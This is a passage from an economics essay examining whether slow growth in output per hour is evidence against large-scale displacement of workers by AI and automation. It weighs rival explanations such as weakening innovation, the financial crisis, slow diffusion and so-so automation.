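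In practice, not all displaced workers find new jobs. ITIF cites a Bureau of Labor Statistics survey in which roughly 66% of displaced workers who had held their old job for at least three years had found another. Displacement's effect on productivity hardly depends on how many do.

| What happens to the two workers | Output | People working | Rise in output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither finds a new job | 100 | 98 | 2.0% |
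| Two thirds find one (as an average) | 101.3 | 99.3 | 2.0% |
| Both find one | 102 | 100 | 2.0% |

If new jobs are as productive as the old average, as the table assumes, output per hour rises by the same amount whether displaced workers find new jobs or remain unemployed. Productivity figures can therefore help show whether machines replaced people, but they give almost no information about what happened to those people afterwards. If displaced workers move into less productive jobs, the rise is smaller.

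American output per hour grew by 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. If machines had replaced 2% of American workers in that year, that alone would account for nearly all of this growth, leaving only about 0.1 points for new equipment that helps people in their jobs, better skills, better management and every other improvement. In the euro area, output per hour grew by about 0.8% over the same period, so with the same displacement, all other influences together would have had to lower productivity by about 1.2%. The argument is harder to make for Britain, where output per hour grew by 2.5% and the arithmetic alone does not rule out 2% displacement. However, Britain's recent figures have been erratic, and few people would explain them by displacement.

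### When a firm replaces workers but the economy saves few hours

Suppose a company buys software and dismisses ten clerks. Total hours worked in the economy fall by less than the clerks' hours if other people now work on building, installing and maintaining the software. Mishel and Bivens mention such jobs as one way automation creates work. These jobs also make slow productivity growth weaker evidence against large-scale displacement, because ten people can lose their jobs while the economy saves only six or seven people's worth of labour. Automation can even cost nearly as much as the workers it replaces, in which case economists call it "so-so automation".

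Some job losses that firms attribute to AI may not involve AI replacing workers. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, told Lichtenberg that companies announcing AI layoffs often say only that they expect AI to cover the work. If a firm cuts 5% of its staff on that expectation and the software does not deliver, its output may also fall by about 5%. Output per hour then stays flat, even though people have lost their jobs because of what managers believed about AI. Slow productivity growth is therefore evidence against successful replacement, but much weaker evidence against job losses from failed attempts.

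Firms can also use labour-saving technology to shorten the working week and keep the same number of people. Baker observes that 150 million jobs at 40 hours a week involve as much work as 300 million at 20 hours. If firms shorten hours instead of cutting jobs, output per hour rises and nobody loses a job, which is another reason why fast productivity growth does not imply large-scale displacement.

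### Offsetting drags and concentrated losses

Technology could displace workers while measured productivity growth stayed slow if other changes, such as weak demand or a shift of hours into low-productivity industries, pulled the average down.

Other changes raise average output per hour without anybody becoming more productive. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* gives two American examples. Tighter immigration policy has removed workers from farming and construction, where productivity is relatively low, and firms have sharply cut temporary employment. If these effects are large, even less of the 2.1% American figure can come from machines replacing workers.

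Hidden drags are therefore possible, but they would have to be large. In Mishel and Bivens's data, growth in American output per hour fell by 2 percentage points, from 3.3% in 1995–2002 to 1.3% in 2007–16. If replacement by machines had contributed 1 point a year more in the later period than in the earlier one, the contribution from everything else would have had to fall by 3 points, almost as much as the entire growth rate of the boom years. Growth accounting cannot exclude this, but anyone who believes it needs separate evidence that such large drags existed.

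Concentrated losses are a more serious problem for the argument because they don't depend on a coincidence. Imagine an industry that employs 1% of a country's workers and replaces a fifth of them with software in one year. This would be a disaster for people in that industry, but it would displace only 0.2% of the country's workers and add about 0.2 percentage points to growth in output per hour, far less than that growth normally varies from year to year.

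Something like this may be under way in the United States. Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026) describes Goldman Sachs research on a few AI-heavy industries where output per worker is rising quickly while payrolls shrink. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve Board economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly judge that AI has had small effects on aggregate productivity and employment so far, but they see evidence of some effect on people early in their careers and in some narrow occupations.

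Applying the test to each industry separately would help with this, and Baker did so for manufacturing. But figures for single industries are the least reliable, as the British revisions for finance and professional services showed. Those are also industries where one might expect software to replace office staff.

### What layoff figures can add

Oxford Economics compared the 55,000 AI job cuts with the 1.5 to 1.8 million Americans who lose their jobs in an ordinary month. The cuts come to about 5,000 a month, or 0.3% of those losses, so by this comparison AI is a minor cause of job loss. Layoffs have stayed in the same range since, with 1.6 million in September 2026 (Newsroom America, *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.5 Million in September*, 2026).

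But total layoffs are a poor measure of displacement, because so many workers are laid off in ordinary months. The United States has about 160 million jobs, so replacing 2% of those workers in a year would mean 3.2 million people, or about 270,000 a month. Monthly layoffs usually range from 1.5 million to 1.8 million, so technology could raise them from the bottom of that range nearly to the top and the total would still look normal. Displacement of that size would be easier to detect in output per hour, where it would add 2 percentage points to growth.

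Employers can also reduce staff without laying anyone off. Newsroom America reports that 3.4 million people quit their jobs in September 2026. If firms used software instead of filling one in thirteen of those vacancies, they would eliminate about 260,000 jobs a month, and the layoff count would not change. The productivity test has an advantage over layoff counts here, because output per hour rises the same way whether a firm dismisses a worker or does not replace one who leaves.

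Hiring data from October 2026 give the sceptics some support. Irwin (2026) reports in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* that finance and professional services, which he describes as vulnerable to AI, led a rise in job openings that month, while hiring and layoff rates held steady. Firms replacing these workers in large numbers would be unlikely to advertise for more of them, but openings do not always lead to hires, and one month's figures may not last.

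### What the test can say about the future

Low productivity growth to date is evidence only about displacement to date. Oxford Economics accepts that the picture "could change quickly" if AI keeps developing rapidly and many firms adopt it, and that gains from new technologies often take years to arrive. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, saw no sign of AI in data on employment, productivity or inflation, but left open whether the effect was delayed.

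Baker gave a similar warning about quarterly figures. He told The Real News that productivity growth had been very weak for three quarters, but that the data are erratic and growth could reach 5% later in the year. The next figure was much stronger. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports annualised growth of 3.6% for the whole nonfarm business sector, but only 0.3% for manufacturing. With growth of 2.1% over the full year, the other three quarters must have averaged about 1.6%. Someone applying the test in August would have found little room for displacement, but plenty in November if they used the latest quarter alone. Neither result would mean much, because the test needs several years of data to be useful.

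Goldman Sachs research suggests that wider displacement tends not to come until a recession, according to Human Resources Director. If so, several years of stable figures during an expansion are weak evidence that the next downturn will bring little displacement. Carollo and colleagues think that most of the labour-market transition is probably still ahead. They also report a sharp rise in investment in data centres and computing equipment, so one of the two signs that Mishel and Bivens looked for in 2017 has now appeared. This spending does not show that anyone has lost a job, but the argument against large-scale displacement can no longer rely on weak investment.

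### How large a wave would be visible

The argument is strongest against claims of very large and general replacement of workers. The table applies the same arithmetic to an American workforce of 160 million, except in the first row, which uses the upper estimate for robots. It assumes that the machines save a lot of labour overall and that people who find new jobs are about as productive as the average worker.

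| Share of workers replaced in a year | Number of workers | Added growth in output per hour (percentage points) | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 40,000 | 0.03 | Robots in 1990–2007, upper estimate |
| 0.5% | 800,000 | 0.5 | Roughly the revision to British growth for 2009–19 |
| 2% | 3.2 million | 2.0 | Nearly all US growth in the year to Q3 2026 |
| 4% | 6.4 million | 4.2 | More than total US growth in any period since 1947 in Mishel and Bivens's data |

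If machines were replacing 4% of workers a year across the economy, with large savings, that would be very hard to reconcile with the figures for output per hour in any large rich country. Even strong drags on productivity would probably not hide the gains for more than a year or two. A rate of 2% would also be difficult to reconcile with the euro area's record, and reconciling it with American growth would require an unlikely explanation.

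Productivity growth is a much weaker test for displacement if technology replaces only half a percent of workers a year. The effect on annual growth would be about as large as the error in Britain's old productivity figures. Over ten years, replacement at this rate would affect about 8 million American workers and leave output per hour roughly 5% higher than it would otherwise have been. Economists might well notice the extra 5%, but they would struggle to tell whether it came from replacement, better management, new equipment or an error in the data.

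## The view that innovation weakened, and the rival explanations

Slow growth in output per hour is good evidence that machines have not been replacing several percent of workers every year. It is weaker evidence about what technology can do to jobs, because growth can be slow for different reasons. If new inventions had become less useful, they would probably have replaced fewer people too. But a financial crisis could slow productivity growth whatever the state of technology, and so could most firms failing to adopt what the best firms already use.

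### Gordon's case that digital inventions matter less

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, is the best-known defender of the view that technology contributed less to growth. In *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (2012), he sorts modern inventions into three industrial revolutions. The first (1750–1830) brought steam engines and the first railways, the second (1870–1900) brought electricity, the internal combustion engine and running water, and the third (1960 onwards) brought computers and the internet.

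Gordon credits the inventions of 1870–1900 and their offshoots, such as air conditioning and motorways, with 81 years of fast growth. American output per hour rose by 2.3% a year between 1891 and 1972, then by 1.4% a year until 1996. The internet lifted growth to 2.5% for eight years, but growth fell to 1.3% in 2004–12. In 2012 an hour of work produced $53.90 of output. It would have produced $49.60 if the slow growth of 1972–96 had continued, and $83.20 if the fast growth of 1948–72 had continued. By that calculation, the digital revival closed only about 13% of the gap between those two figures.

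His explanation is that many of the great improvements could happen only once. Travel sped up from the horse to the Boeing 707 of 1958, and airliners have not become faster since. Americans moved from the countryside to cities and cannot do so again. Gordon (2018), in *Why Has Economic Growth Slowed When Innovation Appears to be Accelerating?*, adds that computers transformed office work everywhere but had much less effect on construction, transport, manufacturing, schools and hospitals.

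Gordon illustrates his view that innovation has weakened by asking audiences to give up either everything invented since 2002 or running water and indoor toilets. Nearly all of them would keep the plumbing. This is weak evidence about productivity, because it compares one of the most valuable inventions in history with a single decade of gadgets, and because much of the value of running water never entered the productivity figures. According to an 1886 survey that Gordon cites, the average North Carolina housewife walked 148 miles a year carrying 35 tons of water. The work was unpaid, so eliminating it did not raise measured output per hour.

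The timing of past growth is also a problem for this view. American output per head grew slowly between 1906 and 1928, when electricity, cars and plumbing were spreading fastest through the cities, and surged only afterwards. Gordon calls this a puzzle and suspects poor data. Others could reply that computers are following the same path, with gains that arrive late. Gordon (2014), in *The Demise of U.S. Economic Growth*, answers that his case does not depend on a forecast of weaker innovation, because productivity growth has already been 0.8 percentage points a year lower since 1972 than in the eight decades before.

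If Gordon is right, people should expect less disruption. In 2012 he wrote that the era of computers replacing human labour was "largely over", and in 2018 that AI was replacing jobs in a "steady, evolutionary way". He pointed out that the United States had added 10.1 million jobs in the four years after Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne forecast, as he reads them, that 47% of American jobs would disappear within two decades. But that is a net figure, and total employment can rise while many people lose their jobs. Some of his other evidence is out of date. For example, he argued that driverless vehicles could not yet replace taxi drivers, but driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in American cities.

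Gordon's own history also shows that slow productivity growth does not protect particular occupations, even if weak innovation implies less displacement in total. Telephone operators disappeared in the 1960s, and by the 1980s word processors were eliminating typing jobs and cash machines were spreading through banking. Productivity growth was only 1.4% a year for most of that time. Gordon's explanation, taken from the economist Daniel Sichel, is that computers were still too small a part of the capital stock to affect the national figures.

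Gordon remains skeptical about AI. Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) quotes him as saying "It's not going to be a revolution" and reports that he has bet $400 on the question against Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist who expects large gains.

### Falling research productivity

Inventors have not become less busy. The number of patents the United States issued rose by 27.9% between 2006 and 2016, faster than in earlier decades, while productivity growth fell. One possible reason is that each advance now takes more work. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested this with a simple equation:

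growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

Research productivity here is the growth rate of TFP, crop yields or the number of transistors on a chip, divided by the effective number of researchers. That number is research spending divided by the average earnings of highly educated workers. A company that spends $10 million when such a worker earns $100,000 has 100 effective researchers, whether the money goes on salaries or equipment. If research productivity were constant, a fixed number of researchers could keep an economy growing at a fixed percentage for ever.

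| | Growth achieved | Research effort | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | Steady, about 35% a year | Rose 18-fold | Fell 18-fold, or 6.8% a year |
| US economy, 1930s to 2000s | TFP growth fell by a little under half | Rose 23-fold | Fell 41-fold, or 5.1% a year |

For chips, the growth measured is Moore's Law, the doubling of transistors per chip about every two years. The 18-fold figure depends on whose research is counted. The most conservative choice gives an 8-fold fall and a broad one a 26-fold fall. The estimate for the whole economy uses TFP growth averaged by decade and national spending on intellectual property, which is mostly research and development but also includes software, books and films. The paper finds similar declines in research productivity, about 5% a year, for crop yields and for progress against cancer and heart disease. According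 to the blog Nintil, Böing and Hünermund later applied the method outside the United States and found the same pattern.

As more people work on a problem, they may duplicate more of each other's work, which would make research productivity appear to fall faster than it does. The authors reply that it would still decline if they halved the growth in research effort to allow for this.

Falling research productivity is evidence that progress takes more research effort, not that technology has become weaker. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as a percentage improvement, so going from a thousand transistors to two thousand counts the same as going from one billion to two billion. They admit that a more accurate title for their paper would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Chips improved as fast in 2010 as in 1975, but it took many more engineers. For a clerk whose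 work a computer might take over, the speed of improvement matters more than the number of engineers it requires.

Falling research productivity also cannot explain the slowdown of the mid-2000s on its own. It has been falling since the 1930s, and growth was still fast in some of those decades because firms and governments kept adding researchers. Between the 1980s and 2000–14 it fell by a factor of 1.7, and the authors attribute all of that fall to greater research effort, which means that TFP growth was about the same in both periods. Their evidence suggests why growth is slow in ordinary times, but something else has to explain why it was fast for a few years and then slowed.

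Researchers also disagree about the cause of the decline. *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?* (Ritter 2026) reports that the White House science office appears to blame how universities and federal funding agencies work, while many economists think discoveries have become harder to make. If institutions are at fault, better ones could speed up innovation again.

### The end of the computing boost

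John Fernald attributes the slowdown to the fading of a temporary boost from computing. From the mid-1990s, American firms made much better chips, connected to the internet and reorganised their work around both. A retailer that links its tills to its warehouse can cut waste and stock a wider range, but it makes that change only once. Growth fell back when most firms had made such changes. Computing is a general-purpose technology, meaning that most of the economy uses it and it prompts further inventions. Fernald and colleagues argue that such technologies typically raise growth only for a time. Fernald and Charles Jones have suggested that computing also made research more productive for a while, and data from Bloom and colleagues show a slight rise in research productivity between the 1980s and the 1990s.

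In this account, the fast decade was the exception and the slow years since then are normal. This claim is more modest than Gordon's because it does not rank computers permanently below electricity. Fernald also leaves open whether the gains have ended or only paused, so a new technology could start another burst. Frey (2026), whose job forecast Gordon attacked, agrees in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* that the computer age produced the only burst since the 1970s. He doubts that AI will equal it because he thinks AI creates a bottleneck that earlier digital tools largely avoided.

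The end of a technology boom can hurt workers, even though one would expect displacement by computers to peak and fade along with the boost to productivity. Gordon cites research by Paul Beaudry and co-authors, who found that demand for highly skilled office work peaked around 2000, when firms had built much of their new systems. Graduates then took less skilled jobs, and some of the people who had held those jobs stopped working altogether. If this is right, the spread of computing disrupted the labour market twice, the second time as productivity growth was slowing.

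### The financial crisis as the cause

The main rival explanation is the financial crisis of 2008. Banks cut lending, customers bought less, and firms may have put off research, training and risky new products. Several economists have built models in which a deep recession lowers TFP for many years in this way. Productivity in France, Germany and the United Kingdom peaked in 2007, which is consistent with this explanation.

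Productivity growth in the United States slowed between the end of 2004 and early 2006, before the financial crisis, so the crisis cannot have caused the slowdown, though it may have made it worse. Fernald and colleagues test this date in several ways. Some of their statistical methods look for a sudden break. Others allow growth to change gradually, and these place its peak in the late 1990s or early 2000s, with little chance that it came after 2006. Even in a model that allows recessions to do permanent damage, the American economy returned to a slower path that it had already joined when the crisis began. Professional forecasters had also begun to lower their long-run expectations before the crisis.

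Earlier recessions also give the crisis explanation little support. Fernald and colleagues cite Olivier Blanchard's study of 22 rich countries over 50 years, in which recessions that followed efforts to reduce inflation raised unemployment for as long as 14 years but did little lasting damage to productivity. Furceri and co-authors found much the same for the deepest recessions in 18 countries. Oulton and Sebastiá-Barriel found that TFP in advanced economies usually recovered after financial crises. However, Jordà and co-authors found that tight monetary policy reduces TFP for a long time.

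The two explanations are impossible to tell apart in Europe, because we would expect a break in growth after 2007 under either one. Ideas take time to cross borders, and the International Monetary Fund has estimated that changes in American industries' TFP take three or four years to reach Europe. If American growth slowed between late 2004 and early 2006, the effect should have reached Europe between about 2008 and 2010, at the same time as the recession.

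Fernald and colleagues favor a common slowdown in the trend as the main explanation because of when American growth slowed. That seems reasonable, but it assumes that Europe follows the United States. Their evidence cannot show how Europe would have grown without a crisis, or rule out that the crisis did lasting harm in particular countries. IMF research suggests that the crisis did more harm in continental Europe than elsewhere, though it added to a slowdown that had already begun. The timing of the American slowdown also does not show why the trend slowed, because it fits weakening competition as well as it fits the end of a computing boost.

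If the crisis was responsible, slow productivity growth is not evidence of how powerful technology is. The crisis could also have slowed productivity enough to hide gains from machines replacing people. Its effects on jobs, however, could make automation look more disruptive than it was, because a deep recession can keep people out of work for a decade, and someone who lost a job in 2009 and never found another may seem to have been replaced by a machine.

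### Leading and lagging firms

Technology might also have kept improving while most firms failed to keep up. Dan Andrews, Chiara Criscuolo and Peter Gal, economists at the OECD, found that in the 2000s the world's most productive firms pulled further ahead of the other firms in their industries. On this view, the problem is slow diffusion, meaning that good methods spread slowly from the best firms to the rest.

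If inventions had become less useful, as Gordon argues, even the best firms should have struggled to improve. Fast growth among the leaders suggests that useful technology was available and that other firms did not adopt it, perhaps because they lacked the skills, data or managers. This evidence is imperfect because studies of firms usually measure what a firm earns rather than the physical quantity it makes, so a company that gains the power to charge more can appear to have become more productive.

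Slow diffusion affects workers differently from weak innovation. Suppose leading firms produce a quarter of a country's output and raise their output per hour by 4% a year, while output per hour at all other firms stays the same. If hours do not shift between firms, national output per hour rises by only about 1% a year, roughly the pace of many rich countries since 2007. But within the leading firms, the same work needs about 4% fewer hours every year. Those firms may cut staff, or keep their staff and take customers from rivals, whose workers then lose their jobs. Disruption would be severe in some places but would not show up in the national average. Much of it would also still lie ahead, because the lagging firms have yet to make the same changes.

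The OECD finds in its 2026 data that TFP growth differed more between countries in 2023–24 than in 2010–19 in two sectors that rely heavily on digital technology, finance and information and communication services. This divergence between countries is related to the gap between firms but is not direct evidence of it. In information and communication, a few countries such as the United Kingdom and Australia did far better than most, while in many others TFP has hardly grown since the early 2000s. In finance, TFP has often fallen in countries such as Estonia and Luxembourg.

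The OECD thinks uneven adoption of advanced technology is a likely cause, and expects AI to widen the differences because it requires data, skills and reorganisation that some countries lack. This is plausible but far from proven, because two years is a short period, finance is hard to measure, and countries also differ in how well they coped with the shocks since 2020. There is little sign so far that the digital industries are shedding labour overall. Between 2019 and 2024, information and communication increased its share of total hours worked by about 0.8 percentage points across 32 countries, and so did professional and administrative services.

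### Digital giants and misallocated capital

Some economists think the computing boom itself caused the slowdown by weakening competition. Fernald and colleagues describe two models of how this could happen. In one, by Philippe Aghion and co-authors, computers make it easier for the most efficient firms to run many lines of business, so these firms expand and productivity jumps. Eventually, each new market such a firm might enter already has another highly efficient firm in it. Firms then expect less profit from innovating, newcomers see little chance of success, and growth slows.

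Maarten De Ridder's model focuses on software and other intangible assets, which are expensive to create but cheap to reuse. Suppose a retailer spends £10 million on a system that saves £2 on every order. With 10 million orders, it saves £20 million and can undercut its rivals. A newcomer with one million orders would save only £2 million, so it would lose money by building the same system and cannot match the retailer's price without it. In the model, as more industries depend on such systems, fewer challengers appear and innovation weakens.

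Both models produce a burst of growth followed by a slowdown, as in the American record, without assuming a financial crisis or a shortage of ideas. But they show only that such a chain of events is possible. Fernald's simpler account would also produce this pattern.

If these models are right, technology can still be disruptive when productivity growth is slow. Large firms with better software take business from smaller ones, whose workers have to find other jobs. Where the large firms also charge well above cost, more of the income goes to profits instead of wages. But weaker competition also reduces the pressure on established firms to automate, and fewer start-ups enter to put them out of business. The net effect on jobs could therefore be positive or negative.

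The OECD (2025) also links the slowdown to declining economic dynamism, and puts some of the blame on the rising cost of complying with regulations. It estimates that potential growth in GDP per head across its members has fallen from about 2.2% a year in the late 1990s to 1.4%. If regulation is an important cause, it may be slowing displacement as well as productivity growth, and deregulation could speed up both.

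Italy and Spain need a separate explanation, because their TFP was already falling while other economies were booming. Too much of the cheap capital that came with the euro went to the wrong firms, such as a well-connected builder instead of a more efficient manufacturer. This misallocation can explain why southern Europe fell behind, but not why the United States slowed a decade later. It also makes TFP a particularly poor guide to automation in those countries, since a Spanish factory could have replaced half its workers with robots in 2005 and national TFP would still have fallen.

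### Whether AI is making research more productive

The view that innovation has weakened describes the years up to about 2019 and may not hold for AI. AI systems have now solved famous open problems in mathematics, and AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has contributed to a Nobel Prize. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) write that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, citing OpenAI's solution of a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They still expect economic growth to respond slowly.

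If research productivity keeps falling by 5.1% a year, research effort has to double about every 14 years to keep growth steady. AI could supply that effort. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that once artificial researchers are as capable as human ones, adding computing power will add researchers, and this could far outweigh the growing difficulty of research. Computing power can grow much faster than 5% a year, which supports the argument. But the argument depends on the shortage being one of researchers, rather than of laboratories, patients for trials or time to run experiments.

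*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, surveyed more than 600 scientists and analysed 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini. Nearly half of the scientists use AI every day. On average they report saving almost seven hours a week, most of which they put into more research.

A scientist who saves seven hours in a 40-hour week produces in 33 hours what used to take 40, a gain of about 21%. If all researchers gained that much and the gain carried through to finished discoveries, it would offset just under four years of decline at the rate Bloom and colleagues found. To reverse the trend, AI would have to keep delivering gains of that size every few years. That may well happen, given how quickly the systems are improving, but a single survey cannot show it.

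Speeding up one task may also do little to speed up the whole project. If half the work on a new drug is analysis and half is laboratory testing, even instant analysis only doubles the speed of the project. Codreanu and colleagues find signs of this problem, with scientists reporting more demand for checking AI output and a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that nearly half of the 637 researchers surveyed had such a backlog. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* also reports that AI helps less in the laboratory.

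OpenAI's own data suggest the same. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) reports that reading and writing made up more than half of the scientific messages sent by 1,819 academic scientists on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. In the accompanying survey, 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. Respondents had chosen to sign up for the product, so their optimism is not surprising, and the figure measures what they expected, not whether discovery sped up.

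Using AI may help individual scientists but also do some harm to science as a whole. Huxiu's *AI for Science最难学会的，是换一个问题* (2026) describes a *Nature* study of 41.3 million papers, in which scientists who used AI published more, attracted more citations and became project leaders earlier. But as AI spread, the range of topics that scientists studied shrank by 4.63%, and interaction between scientists fell by 22%. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) similarly finds that the range of ideas in 39 million papers narrowed after ChatGPT appeared. In the same work, 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated ideas based on their own papers. Models that reason step by step explored a wider range of ideas than simpler models, so part of the narrowing may be due to older systems.

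AlphaFold 2 had the opposite effect on the direction of research. *Bridging Distant Ideas*, a 2026 paper on AI and innovation, cites work by Hill and Stein, who found that basic research increased on proteins with previously unknown structures, compared with proteins that scientists already understood. The paper also describes models by Joshua Gans in which moderately capable AI leads scientists to fill gaps in familiar fields, and only very capable AI leads them to new ones.

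Publications and citations are poor substitutes for the measure that Bloom and colleagues use. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) identifies at least five measures of research productivity and finds that they do not move together. It cites Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who observe that the number of papers has grown enormously over the past century while measures of major breakthroughs have stayed flat. They expect AI to widen that gap.

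AI has clearly made many research tasks faster and has solved problems that people could not. No study has yet shown that it raises economic growth per researcher, and the technology is too new for productivity figures to show whether it does. The weak-innovation view is therefore a poor basis for predicting that AI will cause little disruption. Even if digital inventions raised productivity less between 2005 and 2019, and displaced fewer people as a result, AI can already do kinds of work that they could not.

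## The view that workers can be displaced with little productivity gain

AI might also replace many people without making the economy much more productive. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, whose robot study Baker was answering in 2017, have explained how this could happen when machines cost nearly as much as the workers they replace. William Baumol described another way in the 1960s, in which workers move from industries where technology improves quickly to ones where it hardly improves.

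### Tasks, machines and the demand for labour

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a list of tasks. Making a shirt involves design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting and sales, and either people or capital (machines and software) can do each of them. Automation means that capital becomes able to do a task that previously needed a person. It affects the demand for labour, which they measure by the total pay of all workers, in two ways:

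change in labour demand = productivity effect + displacement effect

The displacement effect always reduces demand for labour, because workers lose tasks to machines, and it also lowers labour's share of income. The productivity effect raises demand for labour, because cheaper production lets firms sell more, and they then need more people for the tasks that machines cannot do.

Suppose wages make up two thirds of GDP, and machines take over tasks worth 5% of GDP. Labour's share drops from 66.7% to 61.7%, a fall of 7.5%. Total pay is output multiplied by labour's share, so it falls unless output grows by about 8%. If the machines are only slightly cheaper than the workers, prices barely fall, customers buy little more, and output grows by much less than that. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such machines "so-so technologies" and give automated customer service as an example. They consider them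 a greater threat to jobs and wages than brilliant inventions, which make the economy much richer.

The saving depends on wages as well as on the machine, since replacing scarce, expensive workers saves more. Factories in Germany, Japan and South Korea were running short of middle-aged workers, and Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that this may be why automation appears to have gone better for workers there than in the United States.

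Technology also creates tasks for people, such as database design and computer security. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect, and it raises labour's share of income. They found that about half of American employment growth between 1980 and 2015 was in occupations where job titles or tasks had changed.

American farming shows how these effects can combine. Between about 1850 and 1870, when farming made up a third of the economy, horse-powered reapers and harvesters helped cut labour's share of farm income from 33% to 17%. Demand for labour across the economy still grew. Activity shifted from farms to industry, which needed more labour, and labour's share of industrial income rose from 47% in 1850 to 55% in 1890 as factories created new kinds of jobs.

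### How much TFP a given saving produces

A theorem by Charles Hulten gives the approximate gain from automation:

TFP gain ≈ share of GDP in the automated tasks × average cost saving

If the tasks are worth 5% of GDP and machines do them 5% more cheaply, TFP rises by 5% of 5%, or 0.25%. If machines do them 30% more cheaply, it rises by 1.5%.

In *Automation*, a review of the research, Restrepo (2023) splits the first term into labour's share of income and the share of workers' tasks that machines take over. The gain is the product of these two shares and the average saving. In the example, the tasks are worth 7.5% of all wages and labour's share of income is two thirds, which gives the same 5% of GDP.

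If the people doing these tasks earn average pay, they make up 7.5% of the workforce, or about 12 million Americans. Replacing them all over ten years with machines that save 5% would add only 0.025 percentage points a year to TFP growth, and a 30% saving would add 0.15 points. Estimates of TFP growth for the same country and period differ by more than that between versions of the EU KLEMS database.

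The formula is an approximation that works best for small changes, leaves out new tasks and products, and holds only if wages and prices reflect true costs. Economists also use it to forecast AI's effect on TFP.

### Why output per hour still rises

People who argue about jobs and productivity often don't say which measure of productivity they mean, and for so-so automation the choice matters a great deal. If output in the example stays the same and the displaced workers find no other work, hours fall by 7.5% and output per hour rises by 8.1%, whether the machines save 5% or 30%. With a 5% saving, nearly all of the rise comes from capital deepening.

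Slow TFP growth is therefore much weaker evidence against displacement than slow growth in output per hour. A rise of 8.1% spread over ten years would add about 0.8 points a year, as much as euro-area output per hour grew over the year to the third quarter of 2026.

Studies of factory automation also find large increases in output per worker. Restrepo's review reports that going from no robots to ten per thousand workers, the level in metalworking, raised an American industry's value added by 12.5% and cut its employment by 6.25%, so output per worker rose by about 20%. But Restrepo warns that if one firm sells more per worker than a competitor that pays the same wages, this shows that it uses more capital or more skilled staff, not that it is more efficient.

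Output per hour rises less if a country rents its machines or software from abroad. Suppose British firms replace the same workers with American software that costs 5% less. The payments are imports, so they reduce British GDP by 4.75%. Hours fall by 7.5%, and output per hour rises by about 3% instead of 8.1%. Slow growth in output per hour is therefore somewhat weaker evidence against displacement in countries that buy most of their AI from abroad.

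### American labour demand since 1947

Acemoglu and Restrepo applied their model to total pay per head in the American private sector, using data on 43 industries for 1947–87 and 61 industries for 1987–2017. For each industry, they took the change in labour's share of income and subtracted the part they expected from changes in the cost of labour and capital. They attributed the remainder to tasks moving between people and machines, counting it as displacement if it was negative over a five-year window and as reinstatement if it was positive.

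| Contribution to growth in total pay per head (% a year) | 1947–87 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity effect | 2.4 | 1.54 |
| Displacement effect | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| Reinstatement effect | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| Growth in total pay per head | 2.5 | 1.33 |

(Shifts between industries and changes in the relative cost of labour and capital had small effects, which the table leaves out.)

Before 1987, new tasks made up for the ones that workers lost. Over the next thirty years they made up for only half, and the shortfall reduced labour demand by about 10%. Displacement was fastest in manufacturing, at 1.1% a year.

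Annual growth in total pay slowed by about 1.2 percentage points between the two periods. Weaker productivity growth accounts for roughly 0.9 points of this, faster displacement for 0.2 and weaker reinstatement for 0.1. By these estimates, slow productivity growth reduced the demand for labour much more than faster automation did. The estimates are also compatible with the skeptics' arithmetic, because displacement of 0.7% a year is close to the 0.5% at which output per hour becomes a poor test, and few economists would notice a rise of 0.2 points in the national figures.

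Acemoglu and Restrepo regard their estimates as lower bounds, because an industry can automate old tasks and create new ones within the same five years, and the two partly cancel out. But their method could overstate displacement, because they attribute to automation any fall in labour's share that costs do not explain. Moving work abroad also lowers labour's share, as does growing market power of the kind in De Ridder's model.

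To check this, they compared the estimates with direct measures of automation. The estimated losses for labour were larger in industries with more robots, more routine jobs and more automated factory equipment, even after they allowed for Chinese imports and offshoring. Restrepo also cites their later work on 49 industries, in which single-purpose machines, specialised software and robots explain about half of the fall in labour's share between 1987 and 2016. Automation thus appears to be an important part of what they measured, but probably not all of it.

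### When machines replace well-paid workers

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, argue that TFP can stay flat even when automation saves firms a lot of money. Some jobs pay more than the worker could earn elsewhere, perhaps because of a union contract, a licensing rule or an employer who pays extra to keep staff motivated. Economists call this extra pay a rent, and it gives firms a reason to automate these jobs first.

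Suppose a factory pays a welder $27 an hour, and the welder's best alternative job pays $20. If the factory replaces the welder with a robot that costs $24 an hour, it saves $3 an hour, but the welder loses $7. The economy as a whole loses $4, because it spends $24 on the robot to free an hour of work that is worth only $20 elsewhere.

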